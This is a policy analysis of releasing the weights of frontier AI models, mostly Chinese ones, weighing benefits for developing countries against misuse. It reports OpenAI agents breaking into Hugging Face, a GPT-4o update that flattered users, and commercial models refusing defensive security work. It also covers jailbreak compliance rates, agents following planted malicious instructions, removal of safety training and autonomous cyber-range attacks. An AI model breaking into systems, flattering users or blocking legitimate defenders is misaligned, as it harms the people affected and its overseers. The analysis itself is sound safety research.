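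*The Global South's new AI architects* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, had made this argument six months earlier. It concluded that no country should base national infrastructure on a service that another country can cut off by changing its export laws. A university in Brazil or a bank in South Africa can run downloaded weights on its own servers, and after that "the technology is theirs". The article is enthusiastic about Chinese AI, but the ban on Fable 5 has since made its main point harder to dismiss.

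Chinese officials usually argue against monopolies rather than warn that services could be switched off. At a news conference in June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, said China had promoted an open-source ecosystem and rejected closed, exclusive development and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Users tend to talk about control. Foong Chee Mun, who runs YTL AI Labs, part of a Malaysian conglomerate, worries that a closed system's creator will always control it. "Open-source is something that you can control," he told The Wire China. Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at a Kenyan university, values being able to keep sensitive data local, and points to health care, finance and public administration in The Standard's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*.

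Downloading a model's weights does not free a country from dependence on foreign hardware. Running Kimi K3 takes many advanced chips, each with dozens of gigabytes of fast memory, and few companies make them. The United States already restricts sales of these chips to China and could restrict sales to other countries. A country cut off from new chips could keep running the model on those it had, but it could not easily expand the service or replace broken parts. Small models are much less exposed to such restrictions because they run on widely available computers.

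### Outside scrutiny, and the exchange in Paris

The most prominent public argument over whether openness makes AI safer took place at a panel in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek published R1. The panel included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report.

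Fu argued that building AI on open source was the most effective way to keep it from doing harm, because it gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that the secrecy of the giant companies makes people nervous. Bengio disagreed, saying that open source also leaves the technology open to criminals, but he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. The BBC reported this exchange in *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. An account from Fu's own institute, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), agrees on all the main points, including Bengio's concession, and adds that Fu acknowledged the risks of open source but found the complete opacity of some companies' models more worrying.

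Fu and Bengio disagreed less than the BBC's headline suggests. Fu was talking about faults that well-meaning people find and want to fix, and Bengio about people who want to exploit the model, so both can be right about the same release.

Fu's point about detecting problems is well supported. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, explains what outsiders can do with a model's weights but not through an API: check whether the model behaves as its developer claims, attack it with the tools a real attacker would use, and do some kinds of research into how it reaches its answers. For example, nobody outside Moonshot could confirm even the size of Kimi K3 until the company uploaded the weights.

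Solving the problems is harder because, as Tse and colleagues note, a correction to open weights works only for downstream developers who adopt it. If a researcher finds that K3 gives dangerous help and warns the public, the warning also reaches people who want that help.

Weights also give a ministry only part of the information it might want. Without the training data, an outside auditor cannot look up which texts shaped a model's account of a border dispute, for example, and has to infer this from the model's answers. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford computer scientist Landay says, "Open weights answer 'Can I run this?'" In his view, only full open source answers the question of whether a model can be trusted, and American and Chinese laboratories are nowhere close to offering that.

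A closed developer could let selected researchers examine its weights under contract, which would provide some scrutiny without publication. Advocates of equity fairly object that the company would choose its own examiners, probably most of them from rich countries.

### Open models for defenders

Someone who protects a hospital's computers needs many of the skills of someone who attacks them. Both look for weaknesses, and a defender often has to write a working attack to prove that a weakness is real. Closed models may refuse to help with this work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Moonshot's tests. The developer of a closed model can make exceptions for defenders it trusts, but it is more likely to know an American bank than a hospital in Nairobi.

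Tse and colleagues argue that open weights get around this difficulty because defenders can inspect and adapt a model, then run it on their own machines to find vulnerabilities and respond to intrusions. Defenders also depend less on a handful of providers and need not disclose their weak points to another company. The argument is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Tse and colleagues do not measure how much defenders gain from a release or compare it with what attackers gain. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind their framework, is also in the business of publishing open models.

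Model size matters more for defenders than for most other users in developing countries. A defender needs a model about as good as the attacker's, whereas a farmer doesn't need a better model just because a farmer in another country has one. If criminals can use the strongest open model, a defender with a small one is at a disadvantage. This is the best equity argument for publishing frontier weights in particular, though publishing them also creates part of the threat that defenders face.

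Gomes adds that restrictions might not even reduce the danger. If poorer countries lose access to open models and get nothing in exchange, he expects people to turn to informal channels, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, which nobody monitors. He cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That case shows that people evade controls on chips, but it is only indirect evidence about weights. Weights are easier to smuggle than chips because they are files, but nobody can smuggle them if they never leave the developer. Gomes wants developers to distribute weights widely, though not unconditionally, and chip makers to build in ways of verifying how people use their chips. He accepts that the equalising effect of open weights and their security risks are "inseparable".

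### How much people use the Chinese models

Developers use Chinese open models heavily by any available count. Alibaba has released over 460 Qwen models and reports more than 3 billion downloads of them. Other people have made more than 300,000 derivatives by modifying Qwen's weights.

Rai, following Alibaba's statement, reports the 3 billion downloads as a six-month total and compares it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, while the American figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen still led that year with about 2.045 billion downloads, nearly five times Google's number and nine times Meta's.

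Other counts show the same trend but differ on its size. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 per cent. An earlier Stanford analysis, reported by The Decoder, put Chinese developers' share at only 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers.

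Researchers use the Chinese models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of models. Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of them, Google's open Gemma family in 1.9 per cent and OpenAI's open model in 0.7 per cent. Of the papers that used an open-weight family, 60.5 per cent used a Chinese one.

None of these figures shows how many users live in poorer countries, and downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers. The evidence from developing countries is mainly individual cases, such as JibuDocs and Sunflower. ECNS's *China spurs Africa's leap in AI technology* (2026) describes another, a Nairobi business whose programmers are developing an app to recognise crop disease from a phone photograph. Most of the African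 cases come from Chinese state media, which have a strong incentive to pick successes. The Wire China's reporting from Southeast Asia is more independent and includes less flattering detail. A Jakarta researcher told its reporter that developers in Indonesia think Claude is the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one".

### Whether equity needs the largest weights

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory, so their size is a good first test of who can use them. A model stored at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter takes up as many bytes as it has parameters. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves that, usually with some loss of accuracy. A powerful AI server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes (GB) each has 1,128 GB of fast memory, or about 1.1 terabytes (TB).

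| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 397 GB | About 200 GB | Two of the server's eight chips |
| DeepSeek V4, largest version | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | One server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | Two servers |

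These are minimum figures. K3's download is 1.56 TB, slightly larger than the 4-bit figure, and each user's conversation takes up additional memory while the model is running. Some designs save computation without saving memory. The "A17B" in the name of Alibaba's model means it uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, but the server still has to hold all 397 billion in memory.

A ministry with an ordinary computer room can use the 8-billion-parameter model to sort letters, search its files or draft translations without sending anything abroad. With a few GPUs, it could run the Qwen model for harder work such as programming or analysing long legal documents. K3 would require two top-end servers and staff who can run them. A finance or health ministry in a middle-income country could probably manage that, and might want to if the work was confidential. But many of the countries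 on whose behalf officials defend open source could not run K3.

The small model is enough for a university to teach students how language models work and to adapt one to a local language. Researchers who want to study how frontier models behave need the weights of larger models, since a small one may lack the abilities or faults that interest them. They can rent servers for a few days, which costs far less than owning them. Even so, the Linux Foundation (2025) calls access to public computing power a major bottleneck for researchers in open-source AI.

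A small firm will rarely run K3 itself. JibuDocs' entire $25,000 budget would not buy a server that can run it. Small firms can still benefit from the release because several companies host K3's weights and can compete on price. For most products, the small or medium model is enough, and a firm can run it on a machine in its office.

The evidence on demand mostly points the same way. According to 国际在线's summary, most of the African developers in the New York Times report wanted something that would run reliably on limited hardware, rather than the most advanced technology. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That figure comes from a summary of Hugging Face's August report, and download counts understate the importance of large hosted models, but these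 limitations probably don't account for so large a share. Some users do want large models, including Tze Jin Shee, who works for a Malaysian consultancy that advises companies on AI. "We want the biggest model," he told The Wire China, and no Western developer was offering one with open weights.

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, since serving and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Their argument unintentionally gives another reason to doubt the equity case, because a poor ministry would face the same barrier as a poor criminal. Anyone who uses the cost of hardware to play down the danger of frontier weights has to accept that it also reduces their value for equity.

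Defenders of full release have two good replies. One is that a country does not need a server in every ministry. A local cloud company can buy the hardware, host a large model and sell access to hundreds of customers, who share the cost and keep their data in the country. This works well in Malaysia or Brazil and less well in the many countries where no cloud region offers GPUs, although a neighbouring country could host the model for them. Licence terms like K3's may also hinder larger hosting companies. And the developer may not need to publish the weights for this purpose, since it could supply them privately to one trusted host in each country. Those countries would keep most of their independence because the host would have its own copy, but the developer or its government would decide which countries got one.

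The other reply is that large models help people make small ones. In a technique called distillation, a large model writes answers to many questions and a small model learns to imitate them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 along with several small models trained on its answers. Gomes cites an experiment by Dong and Wang in which the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ran on an ordinary processor at about ten tokens a second, faster than most people read. A team that has the large model's weights can choose its own questions, so it could train a small model in Luganda on the problems of Ugandan farmers. It could also use answers from a hosted model, unless the provider forbids it, as American companies generally do for competing products. The developer could instead do the distillation itself and publish only the small models. Users would then get much of the benefit without the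 frontier weights, but only in the languages and subjects the developer had thought of.

Together, the replies justify publishing large models that fit on a single server, and they show that K3's weights are of some use even to people who will never load them. They do not show that a poor country loses much by getting a model like K3 through a host or six months later. Defence against cyberattacks is the clearest exception.

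### Dependence on Chinese technology

The usual objection is that openness replaces one foreign supplier with another. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025) asks whether China's approach reduces digital inequality or rearranges it to China's advantage. Wu, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, is broadly sympathetic to the 2025 Action Plan but finds that it has no mechanism for carrying out its promises of fair technology transfer. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes open models as a way for Beijing to extend its ecosystem abroad.

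Some Chinese authors are just as frank about the strategy. The journal article *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From open-source code to open weights") explains the country's preference for open weights partly as a response to American limits on chips. Wide use of Chinese models spreads Chinese technology and speeds up the work of adapting them to Chinese-made chips. The article also expresses the hope that open weights will become infrastructure that benefits everyone, and it treats this goal as compatible with the strategic ones.

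The dependence could come from the cloud services and technical support that surround the weights. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reports its chairman telling a summit in Dubai that companies offering the full range of AI technology are better placed to profit from open models than companies that only make models. A free model brings in customers for a paid cloud. Alvin Yap's Singapore start-up, Alteredverse, tests its products with Qwen on its own servers and may move the products to Alibaba Cloud once they are public. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 cloud zones in Southeast Asia, seven more than Google, Amazon and Microsoft report. In Africa, Chinese companies give developers free computing credits and hands-on engineering help. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute of a Chinese government research academy, told ECNS that Chinese companies are exporting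 "models, platforms and increasingly entire industrial solutions".

But customers can leave a supplier of open models. Once Yap has the weights, he can move them to an American, Singaporean or Malaysian cloud, and Alibaba cannot stop him. He could not do that with Claude or GPT-5.6. Users can also draw on several suppliers. The government-backed programme AI Singapore has adapted open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to the region's languages. Nderu wants African institutions to use Chinese models as "scaffolding" to train researchers, collect data and build tests in African languages, and eventually to make systems that Africans own. His plan addresses the objection, since the reliance on Chinese models is meant to be temporary, but it also requires money and skilled people, which free weights do not provide.

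Open release gives users less independence when it comes to future models. Training costs rise with each generation, and nobody has yet shown that a company can recover them from models it gives away. In March 2025, Yoon predicted in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that Chinese companies might come under pressure to restrict access, either to earn money or because Beijing wanted more control. Alibaba has since restricted access for a time. A ministry that built its services on Qwen3.5 in February 2026 could keep using it when Alibaba withheld the next two flagships, but it had no say in that decision or in Alibaba's return to open weights in August.

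## The case against releasing frontier weights

A ministry that downloads a model can keep it whatever the developer later decides, and so can a criminal. The argument against publishing the weights of frontier models has four premises:

1. The developer cannot undo publication.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them.
3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies.
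4. Some models now give real help with serious attacks.

If all four conditions hold for a model, publishing its weights permanently gives that help to anyone who wants it, and the developer cannot detect or stop them. Researchers largely agree that copies are permanent, that users can remove the safeguards, and that developers cannot monitor how the copies are used. They disagree about how much the model would help an attacker and how much of that help the attacker could have found elsewhere.

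### Permanent copies and removable safeguards

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the permanence of releasing weights with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

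Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from a site like Hugging Face still creates a significant obstacle for many casual wrongdoers, because they have to find another copy.

Developers have not found a durable way to protect the safeguards inside the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that a user with enough data and effort can remove them from any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Users have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An attacker who lacks the skill to do this may be able to download a model that someone else has altered.

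Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to another purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage. A firm that retrains a model on legal files or a new language may weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it.

The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it, but a company that hosts the model for customers can. To avoid being observed, an attacker has to run the model on hardware he owns or rents.

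### How much help the models give attackers

The most detailed public comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the largest version of V4.

UK AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

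UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

UK AISI estimates from these results that leading open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even at release, so V4-Pro's lag there must be longer than seven months. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges. It also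 cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

Kimi K3 is stronger than either. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used the same range and ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model tries to build a working attack for each flaw, and the most serious result is running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

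Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is stronger still. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal test in which a model tries to take control of a running program (results quoted in Willison, 2026).

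| Test | Open-weight models | Strongest closed models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacker can run any code | K3: 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones": average step reached, out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; K3: 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones": complete attacks in ten attempts | K3: 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Anthropic's test: full control of the program | GLM-5.2: never; GLM-5.3: 4% of trials | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% of trials |

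UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the single complete attack that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no staff defending it, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers built for the attacker to find. A small clinic might not stop K3 early, though a bank presumably would.

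A low success rate also matters less when attempts are cheap, because an attacker who succeeds one time in ten can try many targets. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. These low prices weaken the argument from Concordia AI and Z.ai that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open models. An attacker can rent time on someone else's servers instead of buying them, although the host may notice.

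*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing K3's score of zero out of 41. That is a fair reading of K3, but it is less persuasive for GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on an internal Anthropic test that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed every time. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The same caution applies to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

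The independent security company Irregular gives a more mixed picture of the older model, GLM-5.2. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular places it in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. On open-ended research problems, which resemble the search for unknown flaws in real software, GLM-5.2 made relevant progress but did not solve any.

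The evidence is much thinner for biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways of testing for misuse: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Only the trials directly measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. The US government's biology test of GLM-5.2 was automated. It recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

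Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. CAISI judges GLM-5.2, an open model, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 may therefore have reached the level of capability that prompted those safeguards. But overall capability is a poor guide to skill in biology, so this is only indirect evidence of risk.

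So the premise that some models give real help is reasonably well established for attacks on weakly defended computers, and unproven for biological weapons.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports these results, along with the view of SaferAI's Henry Papadatos that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

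SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, so its results apply to the hosted service, which Z.ai can change at any time, and not to a downloaded copy. If the hosted service refused none of the test requests, a copy without outer filters would probably not have refused more. But the test does not show that GLM-5.2 will comply with every request.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attacks but don't state a malicious purpose.

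The two results are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to what users say about their intentions. An attacker who doesn't state his purpose gets help without removing any safeguard. The same permissiveness makes the model useful to defenders. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI tested only unaltered versions of the model and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Refusal rates are therefore limited evidence of safety, since a determined group could undo the safety training even of a model that refused every harmful request in testing.

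To compare raw ability, CAISI and UK AISI measured the lag using American models with their outer safeguards switched off, versions the public cannot buy. Someone who downloads K3 has access to everything the testers measured, while a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI may find that filters block the most dangerous capabilities. The lag that matters to an attacker is between the open model and the closed model as sold. That lag could be much shorter than four months, and for some tasks the open model may already be more useful.

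### Who tests the Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and a plan issued by President Trump directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Its first published evaluation, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. Under a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In CAISI's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

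Lutnick's remarks are a reason to read the evaluations carefully, but they don't invalidate the measurements. CAISI found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on its short tasks, and Irregular's finding was close. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. None of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack an agent built on GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American model on five of seven tests.

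CAISI rates Chinese models lower than their developers do. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI (2026) estimated about eight. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. In November 2025, CAISI similarly found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model up to then but still behind the leading American ones. Neither finding gives much reason for alarm about those two models.

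The September 2025 comparison is also weaker evidence against open weights than it seems. One of the four American models evaluated was gpt-oss, which is open-weight too, so the gap between 94 and 8 per cent may be due more to how hard each company worked on refusals than to whether it released the weights.

Politics may affect when test results are published more than what they contain. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. By then R1 had spread around the world.

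### What developers disclose

Outside tests usually come too late to influence a release. The K3 assessment came early enough, but Moonshot still published the weights on schedule. In most cases, only a model's developers can test it before publication, and many of them disclose little.

Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2 without publishing any safety tests. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta, an American company, also released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

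When a company publishes no tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any, and once it has released the weights, it cannot reverse the decision if they object. Z.ai did publish hacking scores for GLM-5.3, but a high score on finding vulnerabilities also helps promote the model.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should do more testing than developers of closed ones, because people will modify the model after release. For example, before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested versions it had trained for harmful purposes and reported that none reached its threshold for high capability. Outsiders would learn much more from a comparable result for K3 or GLM-5.3 than from a refusal rate.

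### Misuse on record

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Releasing the weights clearly mattered, because offenders needed to alter the models and work unobserved. Removable safeguards have led to real harm, though with image generators and not the frontier language models that Chinese companies release.

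Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight language models adapted specifically to malicious tasks. Their existence shows that people want them, but not how many attacks succeeded because of them.

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike described attacks in 14 countries that used a DeepSeek model. This was serious misuse of a model with published weights, but the attackers may not have needed the weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers at low prices. If the attackers used that service, they could have done the same with a closed model from DeepSeek, and the company could have closed their accounts. Publishing the weights helped them only if they ran a private copy, removed the model's safeguards, or moved to another host after losing access.

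How much DeepSeek's release helped the attackers also depends on what other models they could have used. It added little if an older open model or a filtered closed one could have written the same code, but a lot if they had tried American services and been refused.

Attackers use closed models too. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in cyber operations. Those analyses draw on the companies' own records, and nobody holds such records for private copies of an open model. Publicly documented cases therefore likely understate the share of misuse that involves open weights, and counting them cannot establish which kind of model leads to more harm.

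Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, since the models' abilities were improving quickly. The warning is reasonable, but the lack of a catastrophe does suggest that the models available up to then were not enough, by themselves, to turn many people into capable attackers. It is weaker evidence about K3 and GLM-5.3, which can do things those models could not.

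### Marginal risk and its baseline

Defenders of open release reply that closed models aren't secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of AI systems at a high rate, despite some progress. Defenders argue that if a criminal can persuade a closed model to help him, publishing an open one of similar ability changes little.

Imperfect safeguards on closed models reduce the difference between closed and open-weight release but don't remove it, because the developer of a closed model can respond to misuse. Once Anthropic has discovered a trick that works on Claude, a criminal has to find another trick and perhaps another account. A criminal who has downloaded a model has to succeed only once, because the developer can't change his copy.

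Thieves could also make a closed model's weights public. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Keeping weights private therefore offers better protection against criminals than against governments.

The more general reply is that critics should look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Publishing a near-copy of K3 adds almost no risk, however dangerous K3 may be. Looking at marginal risk also keeps people from blaming a model for information that any university library holds.

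*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can apply the idea. The developer rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. It reserves "Critical" for a model that decisively contributes to a severe attack that would not have been possible with an already released open model or a frontier model lacking robust safeguards. Irregular's tests found that Beam could exploit familiar weaknesses but could not carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Beam was in line with comparable open models.

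One weakness of that standard is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable by itself. On UK AISI's range, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and K3 reached step 17 a month later. Moonshot could have described the difference as modest. Two more increases of the same size would take an open model to step 29, slightly past the best closed models in the July comparison, and each developer could truthfully report that it had added only six steps.

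A fixed baseline would avoid this. A developer could compare every new model with what attackers could do at a particular date, or just check whether the model can carry out a certain kind of attack. But a fixed baseline would sometimes forbid releasing a model even though a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. Withholding the second model would protect nobody and would deprive its users of whatever it does better.

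Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for a company that follows others, but a poor one for the leading company or for a series of releases taken together. Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar model with minimal testing. No single developer can control the total risk, which is the main reason for rules that apply to all developers.

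Critics of open release also make a more limited argument that most of these replies don't answer. They argue that delay is valuable even if every ability eventually spreads. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. On this argument, a developer should withhold the weights only until defenders have had time to use the new ability. Four months may be too short for a hospital with old software and no security staff.

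### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering training data aims to keep a model from learning anything dangerous by removing dangerous documents before training. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. If filtering worked, an attacker who removed the model's safeguards would gain little, because they would still have to find the right material and train the model on it.

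The results for biology are encouraging. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data can be ten times more effective than defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filters greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it discarded many harmless documents.

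Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better when developers remove material on a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic, but removing a whole field makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists. A public health laboratory in a poor country might find that the free model is weak in the subject it needs. Researchers also don't yet know whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless texts. A developer's claim to have filtered its data is difficult to check, because model documentation often omits how much was removed.

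Cyberattacks are a harder problem, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack without harming its ability to defend. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking by having it practise, and filtering documents would not remove an ability gained that way. Z.ai would have had to give up that training, and even then a model that is good at ordinary programming would probably have learned a good deal about how programs break.

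## Release under conditions set by developers and standards bodies

Developers have options between publishing every model and keeping all the strongest ones closed. They can test each model for dangerous abilities, then publish its weights by default unless the results are bad enough. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar system of tiers, in which developers must show that a model is safe enough for the degree of openness they want.

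The idea has support in Chinese state media. In *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, a commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV's account 玉淵譚天, an unnamed policy researcher proposes opening basic abilities fully, opening some frontier abilities partly, and requiring access controls and safety tests for high-risk abilities. The commentary adds that China's support for openness does not mean spreading every ability unconditionally.

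The commentary begins with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The site's security staff first tried to analyse more than ten thousand log entries with commercial models, which kept obstructing the work. They then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished within hours. The incident provides some of the evidence that was missing from the argument about defenders, although it is only one case and a state broadcaster has an interest in telling it. It is also consistent with a policy of exceptions, since the defenders managed with a model whose cyber skills were about four months behind those of the best closed models.

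### Guidance from the standards committee

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, is the broadest domestic document that could set conditions for release. *《人工智能安全治理框架》1.0版发布* (崔, 龙 and 叶, 2024) reports that the committee wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, put encouraging innovation first, and described the document as basic technical guidance.

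TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them. DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, and note that it covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

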